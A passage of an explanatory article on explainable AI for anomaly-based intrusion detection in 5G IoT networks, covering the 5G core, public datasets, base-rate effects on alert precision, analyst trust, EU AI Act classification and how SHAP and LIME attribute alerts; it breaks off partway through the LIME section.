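# Explainable AI and trust in anomaly-based intrusion detection for 5G IoT networks

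## What does an anomaly-based intrusion detector do in a 5G IoT network?

An intrusion detection system is software that monitors a network for attacks and raises an alert when it finds signs of one. An anomaly-based detector learns what normal traffic looks like and flags whatever departs from it. In a fifth-generation (5G) network run by a mobile operator, some of the traffic comes from the Internet of Things (IoT), which includes meters, sensors, cameras and machines that exchange data without a person operating them. The alerts go to analysts, who examine each one and decide what to do about it, usually working together in a security operations centre (SOC).

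Many recent detectors are black boxes, meaning that people cannot get a usable reason for an output by examining the model's inner workings. An analyst sees that a connection was flagged as anomalous, perhaps with a score, and has to work out why. Explainable AI is a set of methods that try to provide the reason.

### From the meter to the utility

An electricity meter might send a reading to its utility company every fifteen minutes. It reaches the network by radio through a base station. The base stations together form the radio access network, which connects to the 5G core. Hoger and Owezarski (2026), in *Explainable Anomaly Detection in 5G Networks through Continuous Time Graphs*, describe the core as a set of independent programs, called network functions, that each do one job and call one another over HTTP, the protocol of the web. Earlier generations ran the core on specialised hardware.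 The 5G core is virtualised software, which makes it flexible but lets an intruder on the host machine reach the functions running there.

Before the meter can send its first reading, it registers with the core, and a session management function (SMF) sets up a data session for it. The SMF instructs a user plane function (UPF) to forward the packets and carries no user data itself. The link between the two is called N4 in the standards, and its messages follow the Packet Forwarding Control Protocol (PFCP). In the sequence described in *Understanding Implicit Trust Errors in Core Carrier Networks through Multi-Agent Flaw Discovery* (2026), the SMF and UPF first exchange identifiers. The SMF then opens a session that has its own identifier and installs the forwarding rules for it. Every later change or deletion refers to that session identifier.

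To send the reading, the base station wraps each packet inside another packet (called GTP-U tunnelling) and sends it to the UPF over a link called N3. The UPF unwraps it and passes it over another link, N6, to the outside network where the utility has its server.

A detector can sit at several points on this path, and it reads different data at each. On the radio side, it can read the signalling messages a device uses to connect, move between cells and disconnect. Mubasshir, Karim and Bertino (2024), in *Gotta Detect 'Em All*, built a detector for fake base stations that runs as a phone app and reads only these messages. At the base station or on N3, a detector can read user packets, which it usually handles as flows. A flow is the packets of one connection between two endpoints, summarised as a row of numbers called features, such as packets per second, mean packet size and duration. On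 N4, a detector can count PFCP messages by type or read their fields. Between the other core functions, it can inspect the HTTP calls.

A few messages on N4 can cut off a customer. In *5GC PFCP Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Amponis, Radoglou-Grammatikis and colleagues ran an attack in which a program posing as an SMF floods the UPF with requests to delete sessions. A meter hit this way would stay connected to its base station and registered in the core but lose its route to the utility. Each request can be a valid PFCP message, so checking message formats would miss the attack.

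Encryption limits what a detector can use. Hoger and Owezarski point out that user traffic is protected by TLS, the encryption used for web pages, and that the core only forwards it. Control traffic is also encrypted, but the mobile operator holds the keys. The operator can therefore read the message that opened the meter's session, but can see only the size, timing, direction and endpoints of the reading itself.

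### Regular devices, uneven traffic

A smart meter's traffic is more regular than a phone's because the meter does one job. It contacts the same server at the same interval and exchanges about the same number of bytes each time, so a sudden burst of connections to hundreds of unfamiliar addresses stands out. This is a realistic concern because attackers hijack IoT devices to form botnets, networks of compromised machines that flood a target with traffic. Kumar and Jerlin (2026), in *Intelligent defense at the edge*, attribute the devices' vulnerability to old firmware, poor authentication and unmonitored locations. The devices also have too little memory, processing power and energy to run conventional security software, which is a good reason to monitor them from the network.

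Detection becomes harder when many kinds of device share that network. Traffic that is normal for a camera would be abnormal for a soil sensor, so the mobile operator must either use one model of normal behaviour broad enough to cover them all or maintain many models. Normal behaviour also changes. Manca, Scano and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE-5GC*, note that 5G traffic has strong correlations over time, changing service patterns and shifts caused by reconfiguration, whereas most evaluations assume that test traffic follows the same distribution as training traffic. If the utility updates its meters' firmware and 50,000 of them contact a new server on the same night, their traffic is abnormal but harmless.

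Researchers disagree about whether detectors should monitor flows. Samarakoon, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2022), in *5G-NIDD*, prefer flows because inspecting every packet is slow and many attacks spread over several packets. Hoger and Owezarski argue, in effect, that attacks on the 5G core hide in the content of control messages, which flow statistics do not capture. Both seem right about the attacks they consider, since packet counts reveal a flood but probably not a forged field in a single HTTP call.

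### Three ways to detect an attack

A signature-based system compares traffic with stored patterns of known attacks. *Explainable AI-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for IoT Environments* (Varol and Karakaya, 2026) gives Snort and Suricata, two popular open-source programs, as examples. The method misses attacks that have no stored pattern. However, an analyst can find the reason for an alert by looking up the rule that matched.

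A supervised classifier learns from labelled examples, such as network flows marked as harmless or as port scans. It can be extremely accurate on the kinds of attack in its training data, but it may classify a new kind as either harmless or malicious because it has no examples of it.

The third method trains on normal traffic alone. Manca and colleagues formalise it for the 5G core with a function $F$ that turns a packet $p$ into a row of features and a detector $D$ that gives that row an anomaly score. The system raises an alert when $D(F(p)) > \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold someone must choose. They argue that including attack traffic in training produces optimistic results, since real attacks are unknown at training time. They also remove network addresses and port numbers from the features. A model that has learned particular addresses would flag every new one and miss a hijacked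 device that keeps its old address.

Only this last method is strictly anomaly-based, but much of the literature also applies the term to supervised classifiers. Samarakoon and colleagues, for instance, introduce their work with a discussion of behaviour-based anomaly detection, then train five models on labelled attacks. The two approaches call for different explanations. A classifier's alert can be explained by showing why the flow resembles a known attack. When the detector was trained on normal traffic, the explanation has to show how the flow differs from that traffic, and it may not identify an attack at all.

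The usual deep-learning version of the strict method is the autoencoder, a neural network that learns to copy its input to its output. The copying is hard because the data must pass through a narrow middle layer, which has room only for the regularities of the training traffic. For a flow $x$ with $d$ features and its copy $\hat{x}$, the reconstruction error is

$$e(x) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

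and this error serves as the anomaly score. Suppose three features, scaled to run from 0 to 1, describe the meter's flows: packet rate, packet size and duration. An ordinary flow of (0.02, 0.30, 0.05) might come back as (0.03, 0.29, 0.05), with an error below 0.0001. After a hijacking the flow reads (0.90, 0.10, 0.60). The network has only ever copied quiet meters, so it returns something like (0.05, 0.28, 0.08), and the error jumps to 0.34. Principal component analysis, one of the simpler methods that Manca and colleagues test, also scores by reconstruction error, with straight axes in place of a neural network.

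Setting the threshold is a policy decision. If an engineer sets it at a value that 99 percent of normal flows stay below, roughly one harmless flow in a hundred will raise an alert even when normal traffic has not changed.

### Three public datasets

Mobile operators rarely share live traffic, for reasons of privacy and security, so researchers depend on recordings from test networks. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025), in *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection*, compared two explanation methods on three of them, with these dimensions:

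| Dataset | Rows | Share that are attacks | Features | Attack types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5G-NIDD | 1,215,890 | 61% | 92 | 8 |
| MSA | 25,160 | 96% | 478 | 21 |
| PFCP | 7,199 | 80% | 83 | 4 |

Samarakoon and colleagues recorded the 5G-NIDD dataset in August 2022 on a test network in Oulu, Finland. Raspberry Pi computers attacked a server through two base stations, using five kinds of denial-of-service attack (four floods and a slow-rate attack that holds connections open) and three kinds of port scan. The harmless traffic came from Motorola phones that streamed, browsed and transferred files. The network was "non-standalone", a transitional design in which 5G radio relies on 4G equipment. The software that built the flows produced 112 features, of which Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani used 92.

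Mubasshir and colleagues created the MSA (multi-step attacks) dataset by running 21 such attacks through fake base stations. Some of the attacks locate a phone, drain its battery, or force it onto an older, weaker network generation, and many deny it service. Each row is a signalling packet rather than a flow. The original paper lists 302 fields, while the version Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani used has 478 features. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani describe the dataset as covering 4G and 5G, but Mubasshir and colleagues recorded it on 4G because their testbed did not yet support all 5G functions. The dataset has only 905 harmless packets, so it is also poorly suited to training a detector on normal traffic.

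The PFCP dataset contains four attacks on the N4 link, which Amponis and colleagues ran for four hours each against an emulated core in late 2022. One floods the UPF with requests to open sessions, and another floods it with requests to delete them. The other two alter the forwarding rules so that the UPF drops or duplicates a customer's packets. Amponis and colleagues provide two sets of features, one that counts PFCP messages and one with general statistics such as packet sizes and the gaps between packets. The 7,199 flows in the table exactly match the training file of general statistics with a fifteen-second cut-off, so Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani appear to have used that file. An explanation computed on it can point to a suspicious packet length but not to an excess of deletion requests, which is what an analyst would want to know.

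The harmless 5G traffic in the three datasets comes from phones and one virtual device, with none from meters, sensors or cameras. Results from these datasets are therefore evidence about 5G, and only indirectly about IoT devices on 5G.

### Counting the mistakes

A detector can be right in two ways and wrong in two: it can flag an attack, pass a harmless flow, flag a harmless flow (a false positive) or miss an attack (a false negative). Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. Recall is the share of attacks that the detector catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless flows that it wrongly flags, and precision is the share of its alerts that are real attacks. In symbols, with TP for true positives, FP for false positives, FN for false negatives and TN for true negatives:

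$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP},\quad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN},\quad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

Samarakoon and colleagues tested a small neural network on 143,409 harmless flows and 221,345 attack flows. It wrongly flagged 285 harmless flows and missed 255 attack flows. (Their error table has its row and column headings swapped, as their own precision and recall figures show.) Precision and recall were both about 99.9 percent, and the false positive rate was 0.2 percent. But precision depends heavily on how common attacks are, and attacks outnumbered harmless flows in this test. On a live network, where attacks are rare, the same false positive rate gives a far lower precision.

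The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either is low. When there are several attack types, a detector can miss a rare one entirely with almost no loss of accuracy. 5G-NIDD contains 457,340 flows of one flooding attack, the UDP flood, and just 1,155 of another, the ICMP flood. A detector that missed every ICMP flood would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual classes with equal weight. Across the nine classes in 5G-NIDD (eight attacks and harmless traffic), the same failure would cap macro-F1 at 0.89.

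### Kinds of explanation

None of these measures helps an analyst interpret an individual alert. According to Varol and Karakaya, a black-box detector leaves the analyst unable to tell an attack from harmless congestion, so the SOC loses time.

A local explanation covers one output, such as why a meter's flow raised an alert at 03:10 (its packet rate was forty times the usual). A global explanation describes the model's overall behaviour, for example that it relies mostly on packet size. An analyst resolving an alert needs a local explanation, while a global one is more useful to an engineer deciding whether to deploy or retrain the detector.

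Explanations also differ in where they come from. Post-hoc methods explain a trained model without changing it. They include feature attribution methods, which give each feature a share of the responsibility for one output. The best known of these is SHAP, which comes from game theory. Other models are readable by design, such as a short decision tree, where the path from the first question to the verdict is the explanation. That path always shows how the tree reached its verdict, even if the tree is wrong about the traffic, whereas a post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model it describes.

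Some detectors partly explain their alerts. Hoger and Owezarski turn each control packet into a small graph, with a node for the packet and one for each field value, and train a neural network to estimate how likely each link is. An improbable link shows the analyst which field is unusual, such as an invalid network function type in a request, but not why the neural network gave that link a low probability.

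### Trust, reliance and the people in the SOC

Papers on explainable detectors often promise to increase trust but seldom define it. The standard source is John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 review, *Trust in Automation*. It defines trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that a system will help them reach a goal when they are uncertain and have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, which here means whether the analyst acts on an alert or closes it. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An analyst with 300 alerts waiting may follow a detector she distrusts because she has no time to check it. Another may trust the detector but still check every alert because the security operations centre's rules require it.

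Lee and See's goal is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is. People who trust a detector too much accept its errors, and those who trust it too little ignore it when it is right. An explanation that makes analysts more confident in a false alert does harm, but it would look like a success on a questionnaire that measures only whether they trust the system. Studies that measure what people decide, and whether they decide correctly, are more useful here.

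SOCs commonly sort the analysts who handle alerts into three tiers. Tier 1 analysts review incoming alerts, close those that look harmless and pass on the rest. Tier 2 analysts investigate those cases, gathering logs from other systems to establish whether an attack took place and how far it got. Tier 3 analysts take the hardest incidents, search for intrusions that raised no alert, and tune the detectors. Job titles vary, and small teams merge the tiers. The scheme comes from ordinary corporate security, and a mobile operator may divide the work differently. For example, an alert about PFCP session deletions could easily need an engineer who knows the 5G core, whichever tier sees it first.

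## Why do analysts distrust a detector that scores above 99 percent?

Scores above 99 percent come from tests on recorded traffic. Analysts judge a detector by the alerts it raises on an ordinary day, when nearly all traffic is harmless, and it can perform much worse under those conditions. A better score would not remove all of their distrust. An alert may come without an explanation, acting on a false one may cut off a working device, and somebody may have to defend the decision afterwards. Measurements support the doubts about accuracy fairly well, but the evidence for the other reasons comes mostly from interviews and argument, and very little of it comes from mobile operators.

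### Rare attacks and false alerts

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani trained an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, on 80 percent of the 5G-NIDD flows and tested it on the other 20 percent. It wrongly flagged 37 of 95,833 harmless flows, a false positive rate of 0.039 percent, and caught 147,306 of 147,341 attack flows. Its precision was 99.97 percent.

Suppose a mobile operator runs this model on 10 million flows a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is malicious. The 100 malicious flows produce about 100 alerts. At the false positive rate from the test, the harmless flows produce far more:

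$$9{,}999{,}900 \times \frac{37}{95{,}833} \approx 3{,}861$$

Only 100 of the day's 3,961 alerts are real, which is a precision of about 2.5 percent. The model has not got any worse. Attacks made up 61 percent of the test flows, and precision falls as they become rarer. If $\pi$ is the share of flows that are malicious, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

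Keeping $r$ and $f$ fixed and changing only $\pi$ gives these results for 10 million flows:

| Malicious share of flows | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% (the test mix) | 6,057,638 | 1,522 | 99.97% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,998 | 3,857 | 72% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 3,860 | 21% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 3,861 | 2.5% |

With the 0.2 percent false positive rate of Samarakoon and colleagues' neural network, the last row would show almost 20,000 false alerts and a precision of about 0.5 percent.

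The base rate of 1 in 100,000 is an assumption. The true share varies by network and would be much higher during a flooding attack, which can consist of thousands of flows. SOC software can also group related alerts, so analysts would probably open fewer than 3,961 cases. Even so, for half the alerts to be real at this base rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000, roughly 39 times lower than the measured rate. The test is too small to confirm such a low rate. Even if the detector made no mistakes on the test's 95,833 harmless flows, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 100,000 (at 95 percent confidence), or 313 false alerts a day.

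A detector can score above 99 percent and still raise false alarms on much of the harmless traffic. On the MSA dataset of signalling attacks, Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani report an accuracy of 99.2 percent and a precision of 99.3 percent, but their error counts show that the model flagged 34 of the 186 harmless test packets (18 percent). Since 96 percent of the test packets were attacks, a program that flagged everything would have scored 96 percent accuracy. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani acknowledge that the public datasets contain far more attacks than real traffic does, but consider this unimportant for their purpose of comparing explanations of alerts.

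At five minutes per alert, 3,961 alerts would take 330 hours, or about 41 eight-hour shifts. An analyst who closed them all unread would be right more than 97 percent of the time but would miss every attack. People could easily learn to ignore such a system.

Explanations can help analysts sort alerts, but they cannot change these numbers, because the detector has already raised the alert by the time anyone explains it. To see whether explanations could help with sorting, Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani examined all 37 false alerts using SHAP and VoTE-XAI, a logic-based method that finds a small set of feature values that is enough to force the model's verdict. In the false alerts, both methods pointed mainly to the size and shape of the traffic and to basic header fields. In real UDP floods, those features appeared together with others that describe the route and the connection set-up. The two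 researchers suggest that the false alerts were harmless bursts that resembled a flood, and that an expert could give such alerts lower priority.

This is encouraging, but it rests on 37 flows from one recording, and no analyst tried to sort anything. Analysts would also make mistakes in sorting. If explanations led them to dismiss 90 percent of the false alerts and 5 percent of the real ones, they would be left with 386 false alerts and 95 real ones, a precision of about 20 percent, and would have dismissed five attacks.

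### Attacks that were missing from training

The calculation above favors the detector by assuming that it performs as well on live traffic as it did in the test. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani split one dataset at random, so the training and test data contained the same devices and attack tools. Part of a high score can also come from features that reflect the test capture, such as a flow's start time.

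A stricter test leaves a whole kind of attack out of training. Hung (2026), in *An Explainable XGBoost-Based Framework for IoT Attack Detection*, did this with CICIoT2023, a dataset recorded on a testbed of 105 IoT devices. Hung sorted the attacks into nine families, trained each of seven models on eight of them, and tested it on the ninth and on harmless traffic left out of training, allowing each model two million training samples.

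| Model | Macro-F1, familiar attacks | Macro-F1, unseen family | Harmless flows flagged, unseen-family test | Attacks missed, unseen family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.971 | 0.843 | 5.4% | 7.1% |
| Tuned XGBoost | 0.957 | 0.819 | 0.9% | 30.0% |

A random forest, which also combines many decision trees, missed far fewer of the new attacks than XGBoost did. But it flagged about 11,800 of the 219,639 harmless samples in each run, while XGBoost flagged about 1,900. To compare them fairly, Hung then adjusted each model's threshold so that it flagged about 1 percent of harmless flows. At that setting, the random forest caught 80 percent of the unseen attacks and XGBoost caught 72 percent. On the imaginary network with 10 million flows a day, the random forest would raise about 100,000 false alerts to catch 80 malicious flows.

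Training XGBoost on all the available data cut false positives from 0.86 to 0.21 percent, but missed attacks rose from 30 to 33 percent. Hung attributes this to the model becoming less likely to label anything an attack.

The averages also hide large differences between attack families. Denial-of-service attacks and traffic from Mirai, a well-known botnet, stayed easy to detect even when the models had never trained on them. Spoofing, reconnaissance, password guessing and some web attacks were much harder to detect. The simplest interpretation is that flooding attacks resemble one another. If so, these detectors work best on attacks that analysts would notice anyway and worst on the quiet ones, where analysts most need help.

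Hung's test may still be too easy, because the held-out family comes from the same testbed as the training data. It also uses supervised classifiers on a non-5G network. A strictly anomaly-based detector has no attack families in its training data to leave out, but it can mistake unfamiliar harmless traffic for an attack, such as when 50,000 meters contact a new server one night.

### Abnormal does not mean malicious

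In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson examined why machine learning had succeeded in other fields but rarely reached working intrusion detection systems. Their reasons included the serious consequences of errors, the difficulty of realistic testing, and what they called the semantic gap, the distance between detecting abnormal traffic and giving network operators something they can act on. They argued that researchers tend to stop once they have shown that a system finds departures from normal, which leaves analysts to work out what those departures mean.

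Part of that meaning depends on information outside the traffic. Sommer and Paxson pointed out that it depends on local policy, since a university may tolerate traffic that a company forbids. For the 50,000 meters, the analyst needs to know whether the utility scheduled a firmware update, which no flow feature records. Such information is probably harder to get for a mobile operator than for an ordinary company. A company's SOC can call the colleague whose laptop triggered the alert, whereas most devices on a mobile network belong to customers.

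Feature attribution closes only part of the gap. It might show the analyst that the number of new destinations and the volume of data drove the score, but this only describes the departure from normal traffic in more detail, without showing what caused it. Hung makes the same point about the XGBoost explanations and lists what else an analyst would need: the context of the traffic, a comparison with earlier harmless and malicious cases, an indication of confidence and a recommended action.

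Hung also examined one false alert closely. Its score was just above the threshold, and the harmless flow partly resembled an attack in the features the model relies on. An explanation of that alert would look much like the explanation of a real one, which casts some doubt on Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani's hope that false alerts have a recognisable pattern. Neither one flow nor 37 can settle whether they do. But in Hung's case, the score's distance from the threshold would have helped the analyst more than the list of features.

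Sommer and Paxson argued from experience and did not measure how much the semantic gap affects trust. Their argument has held up well because it does not depend on the type of model. Even a detector that flagged only truly unusual traffic would leave analysts to work out what that traffic meant.

### When acting on an alert does damage

A missed attack and a false alert rarely cost the same. Hung includes this in the choice of threshold by minimising

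$$\text{cost} = C_{FP}\times FP + C_{FN}\times FN$$

where $C_{FP}$ is the cost of one false positive and $C_{FN}$ the cost of one missed attack. With equal costs, the random forest flagged 4.9 percent of harmless flows and missed 8.4 percent of unseen attacks. Making missed attacks more expensive lowers the threshold and produces more alerts. Making false alerts more expensive has the opposite effect.

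Someone has to estimate the harm done by a missed attack and by a wrongful disconnection, and both differ from device to device. Suppose the mobile operator in the earlier example automatically disconnects the source of every flagged flow, and that each flow comes from a different device. It would cut off 3,861 healthy devices to stop 100 malicious ones. This is worthwhile only if a missed attack does more than about 39 times as much harm as a wrongful disconnection. That may well be true for a soil sensor that can send its reading tomorrow, but it is less likely for a patient's alarm. If the operator disconnects a healthy meter by deleting its data session, the effect on the meter is the same as that of the session-deletion attack in the PFCP dataset.

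*Navigating Autonomy* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 27 security experts from 23 organisations about working with AI tools. Sixteen were chief information security officers, and the group averaged 15 years of experience. When discussing how much freedom an AI tool should have, they considered how far the damage from a mistake could spread and whether anyone could undo it. Where an action was reversible and a successful attack would be expensive, they preferred a tool that acted too quickly to one that hesitated. One noted that ransomware can break out less than an hour after the first infection. For major incidents, they generally wanted a person to approve the response, including isolating devices, and they were especially cautious about medical systems and critical infrastructure.

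In the interviews, experts described building trust in a tool by starting it on less important tasks, watching its results closely and giving it more freedom as it proved reliable. One summed this up as "never trust, and verify". Most said they trusted AI, often with conditions, and seven said they did not. Wrong predictions did lasting harm to trust, and one expert had given up on AI for security work after a disappointing trial. If a detector were tried on a live network, most of its alerts would be false.

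Roch and colleagues warn that if experts insist on checking everything, the tool no longer saves them work and the response to an emergency may come too late. They cite Lee and See, who observed that people with high self-confidence and low trust in automation quickly return to manual control. At a precision of 2.5 percent, however, checking every alert is sensible.

These views come more from managers than from the analysts who handle alerts. The questions covered AI in security generally, including chatbots that draft policies, and for most of the tasks the interviewees' use of AI was still hypothetical. The interviews are good evidence of what makes experts hesitate, but not of how often analysts reject a correct alert.

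Most published statements on trust in AI for mobile networks come from Ericsson, which sells equipment to network operators and so has an interest in presenting trust as a problem that better products can solve. In *Trustworthy AI for Telecom Systems* (2026), the company warns that AI's black-box nature could slow its adoption and calls trustworthiness a core requirement, especially in live networks. Its best example is software that switches antennas off to save energy. Engineers used SHAP to check the model before deployment, then checked its actions afterwards with a second method that describes the software's behaviour in plain sentences. Ericsson credits this work with giving the customer enough trust to move from a simulator to a live network. This is a vendor's account of its own customer, and controlling antennas is a much more predictable task than judging an attack.

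In an interview for Fierce Network's *Telcos want autonomous networks, but Ericsson says trust remains key hurdle* (2026), Anders Vestergren of Ericsson argued that the biggest obstacle to autonomous networks is trust, not necessarily the AI, the data or the security. In his view, mobile operators need confidence that algorithms will work as intended before people can step back. This agrees with what Roch and colleagues heard from security managers, but Vestergren works for a supplier and is describing its customers. Mobile operators' own views on intrusion detectors remain poorly documented.

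### Defending the decision

Some of the distrust comes from analysts' responsibility for how they act on an alert. The experts in the interviews wanted results they could justify to management and legal authorities, and a tool that always makes the same decision for the same input. An analyst who disconnects a hospital's equipment cannot defend that decision by reporting that a score exceeded a threshold, even if the detector was right. Analysts would therefore want explanations even from a detector with no false positives.

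Papers on explainable detectors often support the point by citing the European Union's AI Act, which places extra duties on "high-risk" AI systems, including transparency towards the organisations that use them. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani, for instance, present black-box models as an obstacle in environments that they describe as high-risk under the Act, such as healthcare and government infrastructure. But the Act classifies an AI system mainly by its purpose, so a system is not high-risk just because it runs on an important network.

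The relevant category covers safety components used in managing and operating critical infrastructure. *Recital 55*, reprinted by Mishcon de Reya, includes the critical digital infrastructure listed in a separate directive on the resilience of critical entities. Providers of public communications networks are on that list, so a mobile operator can fall within the category. But the recital does not count components used only for cybersecurity as safety components, so a detector that only looks for attacks appears to fall outside the category.

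The European Commission's guidance page *Critical Infrastructure* gives draft examples, including a system that monitors the communication networks of an electricity grid, detects anomalous traffic and alerts security staff. The Commission classes this system as not high-risk because it serves only cybersecurity and works independently of the systems that control the grid. It closely resembles a 5G intrusion detector, although none of the Commission's examples for digital infrastructure covers one directly. A system that looks for anomalies in the grid's operating data to support decisions about load or shutdown does count as high-risk. The two systems are classed differently because of the data they read and the decisions they support.

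According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the draft guidelines treat a system as high-risk only if the authorities have also designated the organisation using it as a critical entity. The same software could then be high-risk at one company and not at another. The firm also notes that a system outside this category could still be high-risk as part of a regulated product.

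In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. It also postponed the duties for this category from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendment lists several purposes that do not count as safety functions, such as user assistance and performance optimisation. Cybersecurity is not on the list, so its exclusion still rests on the recital, which guides interpretation but is not binding by itself.

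The guidelines are not binding either. In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the European Commission leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice and warns that its examples are not exhaustive and may change. According to Secure Privacy (2026), a software vendor, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised final guidelines by the end of 2026.

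As things stand, a detector that only watches 5G traffic and alerts a SOC is probably not high-risk, so papers that cite the Act as a reason to explain its alerts have a weak argument. A detector that disconnects devices by itself might be high-risk, because the new definition still covers components whose failure endangers people or property, and a false alert could silence a patient's alarm. The Commission's grid example does not settle this case, because the system in it only sends alerts to people.

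## How do feature scores explain an alert from a deep-learning detector?

For an alert with an anomaly score of 0.80, a feature attribution method might assign 0.48 to the packet rate and 0.30 to the number of destination ports, so an analyst would probably check the packet rate first. SHAP and LIME are the most common of these methods in intrusion detection research, and Integrated Gradients is a well-known alternative for neural networks. All three compare the flagged flow with a reference, usually normal traffic, and the scores depend heavily on which reference is used.

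### Four scores for one alert

Suppose a detector uses only two features, packet rate and number of destination ports, and raises an alert on a temperature sensor. An engineer can find out what each feature did by running the detector on altered copies of the flow, with one or both features set back to their normal values. The scores come out like this:

| Packet rate | Destination ports | Anomaly score |
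|---|---|---|
| normal | normal | 0.02 |
| as observed | normal | 0.30 |
| normal | as observed | 0.12 |
| as observed | as observed | 0.80 |

Neither feature alone accounts for the alert. The packet rate by itself adds 0.28 to the normal score of 0.02, and the ports add 0.10, but together they add 0.78. The remaining 0.40 appears only when the sensor sends quickly and to many ports at once, which is roughly what a port scan looks like. Any method that gives each feature a single number has to divide this 0.40 between the two features.

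The standard method in game theory is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a team's winnings among its players. Each player's share is the average of what they add when they join the team, taken over every possible order of joining. Here the features are the players, and two features can join in two orders. The packet rate adds 0.28 if it joins first and 0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68 if it joins second, so its share is 0.48. The ports add 0.10 if they join first and 0.50 if they join second, so their share is 0.30. The shares add up to 0.78, the difference between the normal score and the alert score.

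For any number of features, let $F$ be the set of all features and $v(S)$ the score when only the features in $S$ have their observed values. The share of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ join before $i$.

In the example, the formula splits the joint 0.40 equally, which hides the interaction. An analyst who sees scores of 0.48 and 0.30 might conclude that the packet rate was enough to cause the alert. With normal ports, though, the flow would have scored 0.30, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would not have raised an alert.

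### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought the Shapley value together with several existing explanation methods under the name SHAP. They noticed that these methods all build the same kind of simple model around one output, a sum with one term per feature:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

Here $M$ is the number of features, $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ has its observed value and 0 if it is absent, and $\phi_0$ is the score with every feature absent. They then proved that only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions at once. Under local accuracy, the terms must add up to the detector's actual score (0.02 + 0.48 + 0.30 = 0.80). Under missingness, an absent feature must have a share of zero. Under consistency, if a new version of the detector responds at least as strongly to the packet rate in every combination of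 the other features, the packet rate's share must not fall.

Papers usually cite this theorem as their reason for preferring SHAP. However, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, the proof assumes a fixed rule for scoring incomplete sets of features and leaves the choice of that rule open. A neural network needs a number in every input, so someone has to choose a value to represent an "absent" packet rate.

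Lundberg and Lee's definition uses the detector's expected score given the features that are present. This is hard to compute, so the software usually fills in the missing features with values from background data, a sample of reference traffic. This treats the features as if they varied independently, which traffic features do not. For example, a flow of 6,000 packets in 60 seconds has a rate of 100 packets per second. If the software keeps the count and duration but replaces the rate with a sensor's usual 0.1, the row describes a flow that cannot exist. The detector never trained on anything like it, so its score for that row may mean very little, but the software still includes that score in the average.

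The number of combinations is another obstacle. The 92 features that Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani used from 5G-NIDD give $2^{92}$ combinations, or about 5 × 10²⁷. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version, scores a sample of them and fits the sum above by weighted regression. The weight of a combination with $|z'|$ features present is

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

The weight is infinite when all the features are present or all are absent, so the fit has to match the detector's score exactly in those two cases. For the sensor's alert, the fit must start at 0.02 and end at 0.80, so the shares must add up to 0.78. The remaining two scores (0.30 and 0.12) have equal weight. The best fit gives shares of 0.48 and 0.30, which are the same as the Shapley values, and misses each of the two scores by 0.20.

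Kernel SHAP can be run by sending rows to the detector and reading the scores, without knowing how the model works inside. A mobile operator could therefore apply it to a supplier's sealed product if the supplier allows such queries. Because the method samples combinations of features, two runs on the same alert can give features slightly different shares.

Deep SHAP is a faster version of SHAP for neural networks. It computes Shapley values for the network's small components and passes them backwards through the layers to the input, so it needs access to those layers. It gains speed by treating the input features as independent and replacing the network's nonlinear parts with linear approximations.

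### LIME

LIME is a year older than SHAP. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, started from the idea that a model can be far too complicated to describe as a whole and still be nearly linear in the neighbourhood of one input. To explain an alert, the software goes through these steps:

1. It makes many altered copies of the flow by switching some features off.
2. It runs the detector on every copy and records the scores.
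3. It weights each copy by its similarity to the original flow.
4. It picks a small number of features and fits a weighted linear model to the scores. The coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $f$ is the detector, $D$ is a measure of distance from the original flow $x$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity, usually by capping the number of features in the explanation.

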